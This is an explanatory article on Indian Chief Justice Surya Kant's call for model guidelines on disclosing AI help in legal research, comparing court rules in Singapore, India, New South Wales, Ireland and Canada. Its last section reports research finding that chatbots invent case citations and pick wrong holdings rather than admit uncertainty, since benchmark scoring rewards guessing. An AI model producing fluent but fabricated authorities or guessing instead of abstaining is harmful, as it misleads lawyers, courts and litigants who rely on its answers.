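# India's Chief Justice Surya Kant and his call for AI disclosure rules in legal research

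## What the Chief Justice asked for in Hyderabad

Surya Kant has been Chief Justice of India since November 2025. On Saturday 21 November 2026 he opened a conference on legal education in the southern city of Hyderabad, and much of his address dealt with generative AI tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Law students and legal scholars use these tools to find judgments, summarise them and draft arguments. Kant said that banning them would be neither practicable nor wise. He asked the conference's organiser, the Commonwealth Legal Education Association (CLEA), to write model guidelines on how authors should disclose AI help in legal research. Law schools and journals could then adapt the guidelines.

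CLEA promotes legal education across the Commonwealth, a group of more than fifty countries, most of them once under British rule. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies (IALS) in London catalogues its papers, and IALS's *Commonwealth Legal Education Association Archive* traces CLEA to a 1971 law conference in New Delhi and an idea of the Indian lawyer Laxmi Singhvi. Individuals, law schools and other institutions can join. The Commonwealth's *Commonwealth Legal Education Association (CLEA)* lists branches in the UK, the Caribbean, South Asia and southern and western Africa, and activities including conferences, moots (practice court hearings), newsletters and curriculum work.

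The Hyderabad meeting was CLEA's first annual international conference and lasted two days. EdexLive reports that judges, practitioners, academics and researchers attended, and that the theme was about globalising legal education and rethinking law schools. ETV Bharat (2026), reporting in Telugu, says it was held at the Novotel in Shamshabad and that those present included India's Attorney General and Solicitor General, a judge of Sri Lanka's Supreme Court, and CLEA's president, S. Sivakumar. CLEA would have to write the guidelines that Kant asked for at the conference.

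### Authorities and hallucinations

Lawyers have to support their statements about the law by citing an authority, which is a judgment, statute or other legal source. Past judgments carry special weight in India and most of the Commonwealth because courts there follow the earlier rulings of higher courts, so an argument can depend on a single case. Readers use the citation to find that case. The primary source is the judgment as the court issued it, not a textbook's or chatbot's summary of it.

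This system relies partly on trust, because a judge or journal editor will not open every citation in a long list. An AI hallucination, which is output that reads plausibly but is false or has no source, can therefore go unnoticed. In law, the plainest case is a judgment that no court ever gave. Justice B.V. Nagarathna of the Supreme Court said from the bench in February 2026 that she had come across a citation to "Mercy v. Mankind", a case that does not exist (The New Indian Express, 2026). That name might have put a careful reader on guard, but Kant warned in Hyderabad that a fabricated authority can look entirely plausible.

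### The speech

Newspapers quoted the address at length and agree on its main points. Business Standard's *CJI Surya Kant calls for guidelines on AI use, disclosure* (2026) gives the fullest account. Kant began by saying that teachers have long assumed an examination script or a research paper shows what a student knows. Generative AI has unsettled that assumption, in his view, because students can now get a case summary, a set of arguments and a well-written answer from a chatbot almost at once. He assumed that students will use these tools, but saw it as an open question whether the work they hand in still reflects their own reasoning and understanding of the law.

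He gave several reasons against a ban. It would drive AI use out of sight, where teachers can neither guide nor examine it. Courts in the Commonwealth have mostly regulated these tools rather than banned them, and he cited Singapore's Supreme Court, which lets court users employ generative AI but holds them fully responsible for what they file. He also said, according to Hindustan Times, that the profession students are about to join has begun to adopt the tools.

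The first of these reasons is weaker than it seems, because a disclosure rule also depends on people admitting they used AI. A student who would hide AI use under a ban may also hide it under a disclosure rule if admitting it would lose them marks or hurt their reputation. Kant's answer was to pair clear rules with teaching. The published accounts of the speech include no evidence on whether that is enough.

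He acknowledged that AI can help researchers find and organise material, but warned that a fluent answer is not necessarily accurate. Hindustan Times reports that he was concerned about three kinds of failure: the tool may invent an authority, summarise a real judgment but leave out a crucial qualification, or compare the law of several countries but omit those whose judgments are poorly represented in digital databases. A scholar of comparative law could miss the last of these even if every case cited were real, because nothing in the resulting article would show the omission. This risk is relevant to the association because it has members in the Caribbean and West Africa.

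From there he set out what a researcher owes the reader:

- check every authority against its primary source;
- disclose any material assistance from AI;
- remain answerable for what is published.

None of these duties can replace another. An author who discloses the use of a chatbot could still print an invented case if they never read the judgments. If they check every citation but don't mention the chatbot, they mislead readers about who did the thinking, though not about the law. Answerability determines who is to blame when either of the other duties isn't met. It also explains why Kant holds that an AI system cannot be credited as an author, since nobody can hold it responsible for the work.

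The word "material" in the list is hard to apply. It implies that authors need not disclose AI help below some threshold, but newspapers did not quote any definition of that threshold. Correcting grammar presumably falls below it and drafting an argument above it. Finding cases, translating them or reorganising a chapter could fall on either side, so whoever drafts the guidelines will have to set the threshold.

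Kant also cautioned that researchers should not upload unpublished manuscripts, research data or client information to external AI platforms without due regard to consent, privacy and security. The duty to disclose does not cover this, since a disclosure statement comes at the end of a project, long after the confidential text was uploaded. He called on universities, supervisors and publishers to give clear guidance on AI in research.

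He also thought it wrong, though tempting, to treat an AI detector's result as proof of student misconduct. Many institutions run essays through these detectors, which estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. He cited a 2023 study, which Sakal's *AI डिटेक्शन टूलच्या आधारे विद्यार्थ्यांना दोषी ठरवू नका* (2026) traces to the journal *Patterns*, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than three in five essays by non-native speakers of English. Many students in the Commonwealth write in English as a second or third language. Yadav, in *AI detectors incorrectly flag essays of non-native English speakers*, quotes his conclusion that no student should be found guilty "on the word of a machine alone".

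There are two arguments against detectors, and only the first depends on the study. The first is that detectors make too many mistakes about a particular group of writers, which better software might fix. The second is that the procedure is unfair even if the detector is usually right, because it gives the student a number that no one can explain and the student cannot meaningfully challenge.

He proposed setting rules before an assessment instead of trying to detect AI use afterwards. As Yadav reports, he said teachers should tell students which uses of AI they permit, which ones students must disclose, and which would amount to handing over the thinking students are supposed to do themselves. He also proposed changing the assessments. Written work could come with an oral explanation or a defence of the authorities it cites, or students could look for errors in a machine-generated answer.

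Justice P.S. Narasimha of the Supreme Court, also at the conference, cautioned that excessive dependence on AI could weaken students' independent reasoning, critical thinking and decision-making, EdexLive reports. Disclosure would not prevent this, because a student can be honest about using a chatbot for every essay and still leave law school unable to build an argument. Kant's proposals on assessment address this risk more directly than his request to CLEA does, because an oral defence tests whether the student can do the reasoning, while a disclosure statement only records who did it.

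His remarks on citation belonged to a separate technical session, on uniform citation for the Commonwealth, but they bear on the duty to check. A neutral citation is an identifier that the court, rather than a publisher, gives a judgment. The Supreme Court of India has assigned them since 2023. Kant said that a neutral citation, where one exists, should be the judgment's main identifier. He suggested a shared minimum format of year, court, decision number and paragraph, so that a reader in one country could trace and verify a judgment from another. A researcher in Nairobi will struggle to check an Indian judgment at its source if the only reference is to a volume that the library does not hold.

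The Chief Justice also spoke about practical training. His main proposal was that every law student complete a minimum period of legal aid work before graduating, with additional credits for those who do more.

### The request and the headlines

Kant's request to CLEA was narrower than his remarks on AI. As Business Standard quotes him, he wanted the association to go first with "model guidelines on the disclosure of AI assistance in legal research". He addressed his remarks on detectors, oral examinations and confidential data to law schools, supervisors and publishers. A short text on disclosure alone would meet the request as worded. CLEA could reasonably take up the other topics too, since a disclosure rule that ignores how schools punish non-disclosure would be of limited use.

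The Pioneer's headline, *CJI Surya Kant calls for AI disclosure rules, mandatory legal aid*, describes the guidelines as rules, and the article refers to AI in "legal work" where the quotation says "legal research". Legal work includes petitions, contracts and advice to clients, so a reader might think the Chief Justice wanted advocates to declare AI use in court. The article does correct its headline by stating that the proposals are neither an order nor a rule in force.

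Yadav's headline has a different problem. It ends with the statement that students should not be penalised, but leaves out the word "alone". Under Kant's wording, a detector's result could not be the only basis for a finding of guilt, but it could still prompt a teacher to ask questions or be considered with other evidence, such as a citation to a case that does not exist.

The Chief Justice's Hyderabad speech carries unusual weight, but it is not binding law because he gave his opinion at a conference rather than in a court ruling. A law school that ignores it breaks no rule. He also did not address what lawyers file in Indian courts. The Supreme Court is handling AI use in courts separately, through the draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts that it published on 3 June 2026.

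### What he had said before

The speech may have surprised some readers, because nine months earlier Kant had called lawyers' use of AI for drafting "absolutely uncalled for". He had spoken publicly on the subject even before that.

In April 2025, when Surya Kant was the Supreme Court's second most senior judge, a lawyer in a dispute over the Krishna river told him that ChatGPT and Gemini made it simple to gather details of the river's tributaries. "At least I am afraid of doing that," Kant replied, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Intelligence must be used judiciously*. He said people get used to whatever they depend on, and agreed that the tools have very serious biases. The following week he was milder, saying that AI was useful and courts must use it judiciously, though he personally did not favour too much dependence on technology. After meeting chief justices from other Commonwealth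 countries, he also said there was no hype for AI in their judiciaries.

By 9 November 2025, Surya Kant was about to become Chief Justice. The Week's *Judiciary exploring AI-based tools but tech must augment not replace human mind* (2025) reports that he told an international forum of commercial courts that India's judiciary had begun exploring AI for research, transcription and data analytics, on the principle that technology must augment human discernment and not replace it.

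On 5 December 2025, Kant and Justice Joymalya Bagchi heard a petition from Kartikeya Rawal asking the Supreme Court for guidelines on AI in judicial proceedings. Rawal's counsel, Anupam Lal Das, argued that lawyers were citing fake precedents generated by AI and that lower courts had begun to cite Supreme Court judgments that did not exist. Kant objected that there was "no question of unregulated use by us", according to *No question of unregulated AI use by judges, says CJI Surya Kant* (Mishra, 2025). He attributed the fake precedents to advocates' use of unreliable tools and said that lawyers had a professional duty to guard against them.

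The bench declined the petition on regulating AI use but did not dismiss the idea of guidelines. Business Standard's *SC declines PIL on regulating use of AI, machine learning use* (2025) reports that Kant accepted the concerns as valid but thought the Court could deal with them better administratively than through a judicial order. Training in judicial academies and bar bodies would address some of them. Counsel withdrew the petition, and the order allowed the petitioner to send suggestions to the Court on its administrative side.

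Kant made his sharpest remark on 17 February 2026, during a hearing on a public interest petition about political speeches. "We have been alarmingly told that some lawyers have started using AI for drafting," he said, and called it uncalled for. The New Indian Express presents this as a complaint about filings that nobody had properly verified, and the judges were indeed discussing fake cases. Nagarathna mentioned "Mercy v. Mankind", and Kant recalled a matter before Justice Dipankar Datta in which counsel had cited a series of such judgments. Taken literally, though, Kant's criticism covers all drafting with AI, even by lawyers who check the results.

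On Friday 17 April he addressed newly qualified advocates-on-record, the lawyers entitled under the Supreme Court's rules to act for parties there. The Free Press Journal's *Chief Justice Of India Warns Advocates-On-Record Against Outsourcing Legal Work To AI* reports that he urged them to do all their drafting themselves and not to hand it to AI or other outsiders. The next day he told judicial officers in Karnataka not to be afraid of AI. According to Rediff's *CJI Urges Caution On AI In Judiciary, Emphasises Human Element* (2026), he listed legal research among the tasks in which AI could make courts more efficient. He also told them that hallucinations "are not minor technical lapses" and that a judge must independently verify anything AI generates.

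Kant argued against banning AI tools in law schools on 16 August 2026, at a meeting of vice-chancellors at National Law University, Jodhpur. He acknowledged the usual fears that students would grow dependent on the tools, lose the ability to construct an argument, or mistake a plausible answer for a correct one. But according to LiveLaw's *CJI Surya Kant Advises Against Prohibiting AI Tools In Law Schools* (2026), he said that students kept away from these tools in law school would still meet them in a law firm, a company or a courtroom, and would arrive there a step behind the others. He wanted students to use the tools in the classroom, openly and under supervision. Telangana Today's *No outright ban on generative AI in legal education* (2026) adds that he wanted academic integrity and responsible AI use to become part of the curriculum. His argument in Jodhpur was mainly about preparing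 students for work. In Hyderabad, he added the argument about concealment and, with it, the request for a text on disclosure.

### A change of mind or a change of subject

These remarks can look like a change of mind. Surya Kant had been afraid to look up a river's tributaries with a chatbot, but a year later he told other judges not to be afraid. In 2025 he observed that Commonwealth judiciaries had little interest in AI, and in 2026 he cited Commonwealth courts as models for regulating it. He also called for guidelines within a year of turning away a petition that requested them.

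The Chief Justice is unlikely to have changed his mind about AI between his Friday and Saturday speeches in April 2026, and the two fit together well enough because they concerned different activities. On the Friday he was talking about drafting documents for the Supreme Court, where advocates vouch for the contents under their names. On the Saturday he was talking about help with research and administration for judges who would check the results. The Hyderabad speech concerned study and scholarship. In all three he held that the tool assists, while a person verifies its work and answers for the outcome. His position at the December hearing is also consistent with this, since he objected there to regulating by judicial order, and Rediff noted in April that the Court was considering guidelines of its own.

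The second reading better fits his time as Chief Justice. His tone did soften between April 2025 and April 2026, mostly on whether judges should use these tools at all. The remark "absolutely uncalled for" also seems to deserve less weight than his prepared speeches, because it was an oral aside in a case unrelated to AI.

The Singapore rule that Kant praised in Hyderabad covers the use of AI in court filings, although he had condemned that use in February and warned advocates-on-record about it in April. It is unclear from the speech whether he may have softened on filings as well, or may have cited the rule only to show that a court can regulate AI without forbidding it. A student who learns from CLEA's guidelines to use AI openly in a dissertation would be unwise to draft a Supreme Court petition the same way, since Kant most recently told the advocates who file there to do the drafting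 themselves.

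## Choosing between a ban, a duty to check and a duty to disclose

Rules on AI use, whether for dissertations or court petitions, can take three forms. A ban forbids the tools for a given piece of work. A duty to check allows them but requires authors to verify what they submit and answer for errors. A duty to disclose requires authors to tell the reader that they used AI. Kant rejected a ban and wanted both duties.

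A ban is the simplest rule to state, and it protects work that students must do themselves to learn from it. But it mostly burdens honest people, who give up a useful tool while others quietly keep using it. A duty to check protects readers from false statements of law, and it applies equally whether a mistake came from a chatbot or a junior colleague. A duty to disclose shows who did the thinking, which checking does not, and helps an examiner or editor decide where to look more closely. However, it relies on the author's honesty.

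### Where a ban could work

Kant argued that a ban would lead people to hide their use of AI. His argument is most convincing for work that students write at home. Students under a ban have a reason to hide their AI use, and they can't ask a teacher whether they are using a tool well without admitting that they use it.

The argument doesn't apply to a closed examination, where a ban doesn't lead students to hide their use of AI because an invigilator can see what they have in front of them. The ban also gives the law school writing that reliably shows what a student knows, which Kant feared generative AI had taken away. Such a ban is consistent with his speech, in which, according to Business Standard, he opposed "blanket prohibition".

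First-year writing is a harder case because students learn to read a judgment by working out for themselves which facts mattered and what the court decided, and a chatbot's summary does that for them. A duty to check is of little use at this stage, since a student who is still learning to read judgments cannot tell whether a summary is right. Kant's worry that students kept away from AI would enter practice at a disadvantage applies less to a ban lasting one course or one year, which would leave them the rest of the degree to learn the tools.

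A ban on AI in take-home essays is hard to enforce, because a law school must either trust its students or use AI detectors, which produce false positives. Moving some first-year writing into the classroom would avoid both, but it would take up teaching time and would not work for pieces too long to finish in one sitting.

Bans also need careful wording. Mishra, Narain and colleagues, a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, observed in *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations* that nearly all digital tools now have AI in them. They were criticising how the Supreme Court of India's draft rules define AI, but the point matters even more for a ban, because a student who opens a word processor or searches a legal database could break a rule against "AI" without knowing it. A ban would be clearer if it forbade an activity, such as generating or rewriting text, rather than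 a technology.

Few people in India now argue for a complete ban on practising lawyers using AI. Mathuvanthy Mathavan, a partner at the law firm Poovayya & Co, called such a ban "unrealistic" in The Indian Express' *Who is accountable if AI gets the law wrong?* and asked for clear disclosure requirements.

### Singapore's court guide

Kant gave Singapore's courts as his example of regulating AI without banning it. The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Court Users* (2024), issued as Registrar's Circular No. 1 of 2024, has applied in all of the country's courts since 1 October 2024, from the small claims tribunals upwards. It covers prosecutors, lawyers, witnesses and people who represent themselves.

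Under paragraph 3(3), court users in Singapore have to declare AI use only if the court specifically asks, because they are responsible for the content either way. Singapore Courts' *Can I use generative AI like ChatGPT to prepare my court documents*, a page for the public, gives the same rule.

The guide is much stricter about checking. Users must verify that every case, statute, textbook or article exists and supports the legal position they cite it for, and that any quotation is accurate and comes from the source named. They must check against a source known to be accurate, and asking a second AI tool to confirm the first one's output does not count.

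Users must also be ready to identify the AI-generated parts of a document and explain how they verified them. The court can ask about this if it has doubts about the document. The guide does not expressly require users to keep records, but without any, a lawyer will find it hard to answer six months later. If the court has grounds to believe that someone used AI output, it can also make that person confirm or deny it and declare that they complied with the guide, on affidavit if necessary. A user who breaks the rules may have to pay costs, and the court may disregard the document or give it less weight. Lawyers may have to pay costs personally and may also face disciplinary action.

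The guide's only ban forbids anyone from using generative AI to create, embellish, strengthen or dilute evidence, although a user may ask the AI for a first draft of an affidavit.

Singapore's courts therefore always impose two of the three duties Kant set out in Hyderabad, checking and answerability, but require disclosure only when something looks wrong. Singapore is a good example of a court system that manages without a ban. It is not a precedent for the guidelines Kant asked CLEA to write, and CLEA would have to justify routine disclosure on other grounds.

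There are some good reasons to set different rules for courts and academic research. A judge who suspects a problem can demand an answer on oath, while a journal editor can only ask. In court, an opponent usually has a motive to look up every case in a filing, but a dissertation has no such opponent. Most importantly, a judge mainly needs the law to be right, while an examiner also needs to know who did the work.

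#### The rule in practice

A Singapore judgment of 6 March 2026 shows what happens when a court asks about AI use after submissions are filed. The Straits Times' *Two lawyers ordered to bear personal cost of $5,000 each* reports that the case involved three suits over money a man had lent to his brothers and their company. The defendants' lawyer, Goh Peck San, cited two fictitious authorities in his closing submissions, one with the neutral citation of a different case. The opposing lawyer noticed and told the court in August 2025.

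Goh said another solicitor had supplied the cases, but did not name him. The court directed Goh to name the solicitor and to confirm whether an AI tool had generated the research. The solicitor, Amarjit Singh Sidhu, replied that a paralegal who had since left his firm had prepared the first draft, and that he did not know whether the paralegal used AI. The two lawyers had exchanged messages beforehand about authorities they couldn't find. They offered to pay S$1,500 between them and asked to settle the matter privately, so that no court order would mention it. Justice S Mohan called the sum "plainly inadequate" and ordered each of them to pay S$5,000.

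Neither lawyer could tell the court whether AI had produced the cases, but this did not protect them, because they had failed to check. A duty to disclose might have achieved little here. Goh said it had not occurred to him that Sidhu would use AI, so he could have in good faith signed a declaration that the submissions contained no AI-generated material.

The case also shows a weakness in asking about AI use afterwards. The court needed several rounds of questions over months, and by then nobody could reach the paralegal. A note made during the research would have shown whether AI was used. Law reviews whose editors use student assistants, and professors with research teams, therefore have a reason to ask whoever does the research to record any AI use at the time and pass the record on with the results.

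It is also relevant to Kant's claim that a ban leads people to hide their AI use. Singapore has no such ban, but these lawyers were still reluctant to be open about using AI.

The duty to check also applies to people who aren't lawyers. In July 2026, a Singapore magistrate, Soh Kian Peng, criticised a man for citing a fictitious case in an unsuccessful application for a protection order against his wife (Chua, 2026, *Man cites fake case in Singapore lawsuit*).

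#### Singapore's softer guide

Singapore has a second text that is closer to what Kant wants from CLEA. On the day of the S$5,000 orders, its Ministry of Law published a guide for anyone who handles legal work, including law students. The Business Times' *Singapore issues guidelines for lawyers on ethical generative AI use* lists the guide's three principles as professional ethics, confidentiality and transparency. The guide is not legislation, and the law minister, Edwin Tong, said the government chose not to "hard-code" it for now to avoid stifling innovation.

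The ministry also recommends more human oversight where the stakes are higher. Under its guide, a lawyer should review and approve AI-generated court submissions and legal advice before anyone uses them, but checking a sample may be enough for meeting notes. Like the ministry's guide, CLEA's guidelines would be voluntary, so the guide may be a better model for their form than the court circular.

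### What India's draft Regulations would require

India's Supreme Court has proposed a stricter approach for its own court users. The Court issued a white paper on AI in November 2025, and counsel raised it at the December hearing on Rawal's petition, as Mishra reported. The white paper did not settle what parties may file. Tripathi wrote in *Hallucinations in the Supreme Court* (February 2026) that India still had no comprehensive guidelines on generative AI in pleadings.

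The draft Regulations that the Supreme Court of India (2026) published on 3 June would fill that gap. They come from a committee of three judges: P.S. Narasimha, who chairs it, K.V. Viswanathan and Joymalya Bagchi. Most of the draft concerns the courts' own use of AI, but several provisions would bind the parties:

- **Regulation 43(3).** A party or lawyer who uses an AI tool to prepare or submit a document, pleading or evidence must disclose this at the time of submission, in a signed declaration or certificate.
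- **Regulation 43(4).** The court may ask which AI system they used, how much it helped and how they verified its output.
- **Regulation 43(6).** Anyone who submits material that is fabricated, false, misleading or inaccurate because AI generated it bears full responsibility, and cannot plead the AI's involvement as a defence.
- **Regulation 44.** A new AI Content Verification Authority would oversee the standards, tools and protocols for verifying AI-generated content.

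Regulations 43(4) and 43(6) of the draft together come close to Singapore's approach. Regulation 43(3) goes further, because it would require even a lawyer who has verified every line to declare AI use in each filing. A litigant who did not declare it would be in breach even if the document contained no error.

The draft is least clear about the verification authority. Its role is tied to a prohibition in the definition of generative AI, which bars anyone from filing AI-generated content without disclosing its origin and having it verified through "a designated centralised mechanism". Read literally, this would require the authority to process a very large number of filings before judges could rely on them. The draft does not specify whether the authority would look up citations, try to identify machine-written text or do something else, or how long it could take. Indian courts have about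 56 million pending cases, so even a short delay per filing would matter. Mishra, Narain and colleagues recommended moving the prohibition out of the definitions, where a lawyer looking for filing rules could easily miss it.

The draft is more lenient towards courts than towards parties. Officials must take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but the responsible officer may skip verification by recording the reasons in writing. Parties have no equivalent exemption.

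#### Status

None of this is in force. The committee extended the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July 2026. LiveLaw reports that Narasimha promised the Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA) that the committee would discuss the draft extensively in the following weeks. On 28 November, a week after the Hyderabad speech, former Chief Justice D.Y. Chandrachud was still proposing improvements for the committee to make before finalising the draft. He suggested a way for litigants to challenge AI errors, training for district judges, and independent audits, according to Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*.

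The Chief Justice of India would have to bring a final text into force for the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would do so separately for that court and those below it. SCAORA and the Jawaharlal Nehru University group both doubt that the Supreme Court can bind the High Courts in this way, since the draft names no legal power to do so. The university group suggested binding rules for the Supreme Court alone, with a model framework that each High Court could adopt. It also complained that the Court had not published the declaration form that 43(3) depends on.

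Indian advocates already have a duty to check, however. In July 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu & Kashmir Bank Ltd.* that an advocate who cites AI-generated precedents without verifying them commits misconduct. It also told the Bar Council of India to set up a committee on the problem. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And The Indian Judiciary* describes the judgment as a rule of zero tolerance. For advocates, the draft would mainly add the duty to disclose.

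### Different documents, different rules

Other courts vary the rule by type of document. The Chief Justice of New South Wales issued a practice note on generative AI in November 2024, and the NSW Bar Association's *Supreme Court Practice Note on Use of Generative AI* (2024) gives its starting date as 3 February 2025. According to *A survey of guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, the note prohibits using generative AI to draft witness statements and expert reports but permits it for chronologies and summaries. The note also bars people from entering subpoenaed material into an AI system without safeguards, such as a guarantee that the developer won't train its model on the material.

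Ireland is outside the Commonwealth but has a similar legal system, and its High Court made a comparable distinction in a practice direction that took effect on 1 September 2026. Mondaq's *New High Court Practice Direction On The Responsible Use Of GenAI* (2026) explains that using AI on a court document does not by itself require disclosure. But affidavits and witness statements must carry a declaration that AI did not generate their substance, including by "rephrasing" the evidence. Experts who used AI for the substance of a report must disclose how and how much they used it.

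Canada's Federal Court takes a position closer to the Indian draft. In a December 2023 notice to the legal profession, it asked parties to declare AI-generated content in documents prepared for litigation. Hindustan Times' *Why India urgently needs practice directions on AI legal drafting* notes that the court has also promised not to use AI in judgments and orders without first consulting the public.

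According to the same article, guidance for judges in the United Kingdom recommends against using AI for legal research and analysis. India's draft is more permissive, since it would let courts use approved AI tools for legal research. The British guidance is for judges, so it is weak evidence of what a court there would expect of a party.

Law schools could borrow the rationale behind the Irish and New South Wales rules. A witness statement is valuable because it records what the witness remembers. If a chatbot rewrites it, the court can no longer tell whether firm wording reflects a firm memory. The quality of a legal submission, by contrast, depends on its reasoning and authorities, whoever wrote it.

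An examination script or first-year essay is more like the witness statement because it is evidence of what the student knows. A journal article falls between the two. Most of its readers want it to state the law correctly, but universities also use it to judge a scholar's ability when they appoint and promote people. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger in legal education than in court. But law schools should not necessarily copy the Irish declaration word for word because, unlike a witness giving evidence, a student writing in a third language may have good reason to want help with phrasing.

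### Objections to routine disclosure

The most detailed objection to the Indian draft comes from SCAORA, whose members are the advocates entitled to file in the Supreme Court. In July 2026 it asked the Court to drop the disclosure requirement. Choudhury reports in *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* that SCAORA called regulations 43(3) and 43(4) "unjustified", because the Advocates Act and the Supreme Court Rules already make advocates personally responsible for every filing. It also argued that routine disclosure would be impractical and could prejudice litigants or influence the judge.

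SCAORA proposed expanding the certificate that advocates already file with a special leave petition, which asks the Supreme Court to hear an appeal. Advocates would also have to certify that they had personally verified every citation, precedent and statute they relied on. The US federal court for the Eastern District of Texas has a similar requirement, according to Hindustan Times' comparison of foreign rules.

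This is a duty to check that makes a named person responsible. It catches human mistakes as well as AI ones, and nobody has to decide what counts as AI. A judge can test compliance by looking up the cases, whereas a false statement that no AI was involved is much harder to expose.

SCAORA has an interest in the outcome, since its members would have to make the declarations. Its objection to 43(4) is also weaker than its objection to 43(3). Singapore's courts manage without routine declarations partly because they can ask questions when a document looks suspicious, and 43(4) would give the same power. Without such a provision, a court might have to rely on its general powers to find out how a fake case reached it.

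SCAORA's main argument also does not apply to law schools. Students have not been admitted to practise, so the Advocates Act does not make them answerable for their essays. A certificate that the citations are correct would not show whether the student built the argument around them.

#### Whether disclosure would deter AI use

A disclosure rule might make people avoid useful tools. Aprajita Rana, a technology partner at the law firm AZB & Partners, told Financial Express that it remains to be seen whether the draft leads to more careful checking "or to senior lawyers telling their teams to avoid AI". Such an instruction might reduce AI use, or junior lawyers might keep using AI without telling anyone. The disclosure rule would then have led to the hidden use that Kant expected from a ban.

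Nikhil Narendran, a partner at Trilegal, thought this fear exaggerated. He told the same newspaper that the draft only restates a lawyer's existing responsibility and would help the profession adopt AI. It is fair to call 43(6) a restatement, but less so 43(3), since Indian lawyers do not generally have to declare which tools they use for drafting.

Singh (2026), in *When AI enters courtroom, justice must remain human*, argued that disclosure makes responsible use normal instead of stigmatising it, and shows the court that the lawyer has taken responsibility for the output. He would require it only where AI had materially helped with a filing. His argument seems to depend on how many lawyers comply. No judge will think less of a filing for carrying a declaration if nearly every filing has one, but if few do, the honest lawyer stands out and SCAORA's concern about prejudice becomes more serious.

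#### Whether disclosure improves accuracy

Justice Prathiba Singh of the Delhi High Court made a more practical objection in August 2026, saying that disclosure would make lawyers' lives harder. Thyagarajan's *AI disclosure will make lawyers’ lives difficult* quotes her as saying that the declarations would "all become templated affidavits". In her view, the adversarial system already offers some protection, because the opposing party is likely to flag false material.

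Her prediction about templates is plausible, because a lawyer who must sign the same form with each filing can do so without thinking. A judge also can't tell from a declaration of AI use whether the cited cases are real. Disclosure would be more informative if authors were asked how they checked the output, though they could answer that with a standard sentence too.

Her reliance on opponents has mixed support. In the Singapore case, the other side did find the fictitious authorities. But in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, a company law tribunal in Mumbai relied on six authorities that either did not exist or contained invented passages. The bank that had won the case said its counsel never cited them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The first appellate tribunal also missed the problem, and the losing side demonstrated it only in the Supreme Court. No declaration by a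 party could have revealed this, since the parties hadn't used the material.

Opponents also catch some errors more easily than others. Chandrachud said in November that anyone can catch a citation to a non-existent law report in 30 seconds, but a real judgment with an invented paragraph "will pass every casual check". He wanted a person to check every machine-produced citation and the courts to record each use of AI.

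The adversarial argument is weakest for scholarship. Journal referees are usually unpaid and have no client whose case depends on finding a false footnote. An invented passage could go unnoticed until another scholar tries to build on it.

#### Whether all AI help deserves the same treatment

A single declaration puts a carefully checked search for precedents in the same category as a draft that nobody has read. Priyanka, the chief operating officer of Manupatra, told Financial Express that courts should scrutinise AI-assisted research with verifiable citations and source links less closely than AI-generated evidence. Manupatra sells an online legal research service, so it could benefit from a more lenient rule for such research. She supported disclosure and verification in general, and described them as ways to build trust.

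Her point about risk is reasonable, and Singapore's Ministry of Law, which has no product to sell, made a similar one. But a link proves only that the judgment exists, so the author still has to open it and read the judgment to check the summary beside it. The summary may leave out a qualification, which was one of the failures Kant warned about in Hyderabad.

Amit Kothiyal, who heads the Indian business of the legal AI company Legora, said most lawyers now use some of the time they save to verify citations. He too has a commercial interest, and he offered no figures. If he is right, a duty to check would add little work for these lawyers, and a duty to disclose would add mainly paperwork.

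Pressure to narrow the duty comes from some accountants as well as from lawyers and technology companies. *CAAS Suggests Changes to Supreme Court’s Draft AI Regulations* (Saima, 2026) reports that the Chartered Accountants Association in Surat, in western India, praised the draft's presumption in favour of adopting AI but asked the committee to limit mandatory disclosures.

Given these objections, a court could reasonably prefer Singapore's approach, or SCAORA's certificate, to a declaration with every filing. The balance is different for CLEA. Its guidelines could let law schools ban AI in supervised examinations and some first-year exercises, and could ask for both checking and disclosure in dissertations, where the examiner assesses the author's ability as well as the legal content. Journals could ask the same of contributors, and also ask them to keep a record of their checks, which an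 editor could request if a citation looks wrong.

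## How AI answers to legal questions go wrong

Authors who have to check AI output need to know what errors to look for, because some are much harder to find than a made-up case. A few can be found only by reading later judgments as well as the one cited.

### Why a false answer can be fluent

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which produce text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers train a model by having it predict the next word across a huge collection of documents and adjusting it to improve its predictions. When a student asks for a case on some point of law, the model calculates which words are likely to come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

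Legal citations are easy to generate this way because they follow a fixed pattern. An Indian citation usually has the names of two parties, a year, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report and a page number. For a famous case, these details appear together so often in the training documents that the most likely continuation is usually correct. For an obscure case, or where no suitable case exists, the model can still produce a likely surname, year and page number. A chatbot without a search tool doesn't look up whether the case exists. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court cases involving hallucinations, gives much the same explanation in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

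When asked for proof, a chatbot only generates more text in the same way. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

A model could instead answer that it has no citation to offer. Models do this too rarely because training and testing reward guesses, according to Adam Kalai and colleagues, whose explanation Demir (2026) summarises in *Commit or Abstain?*. Suppose a test has 100 questions with five options each, and a model has learned the answers to 60. If it leaves the other 40 blank, it scores 60. If it picks options at random, it gets about 8 more right and scores 68. Developers who compare models by counting right answers will therefore favour the one that guesses.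 If the test took off a point for each wrong answer, the same guesses would lower the score to about 36. That scoring would be closer to how lawyers judge answers, since a wrong citation harms them far more than being told to look elsewhere.

Demir tested how often models guess, using 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case but omits its holding, the statement of what the case decided. The model has to pick the missing holding from a list. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding on the list with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was another option on the list, "none of these". Six generative models still picked a holding for 38% to 86% of those passages. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, did worst.

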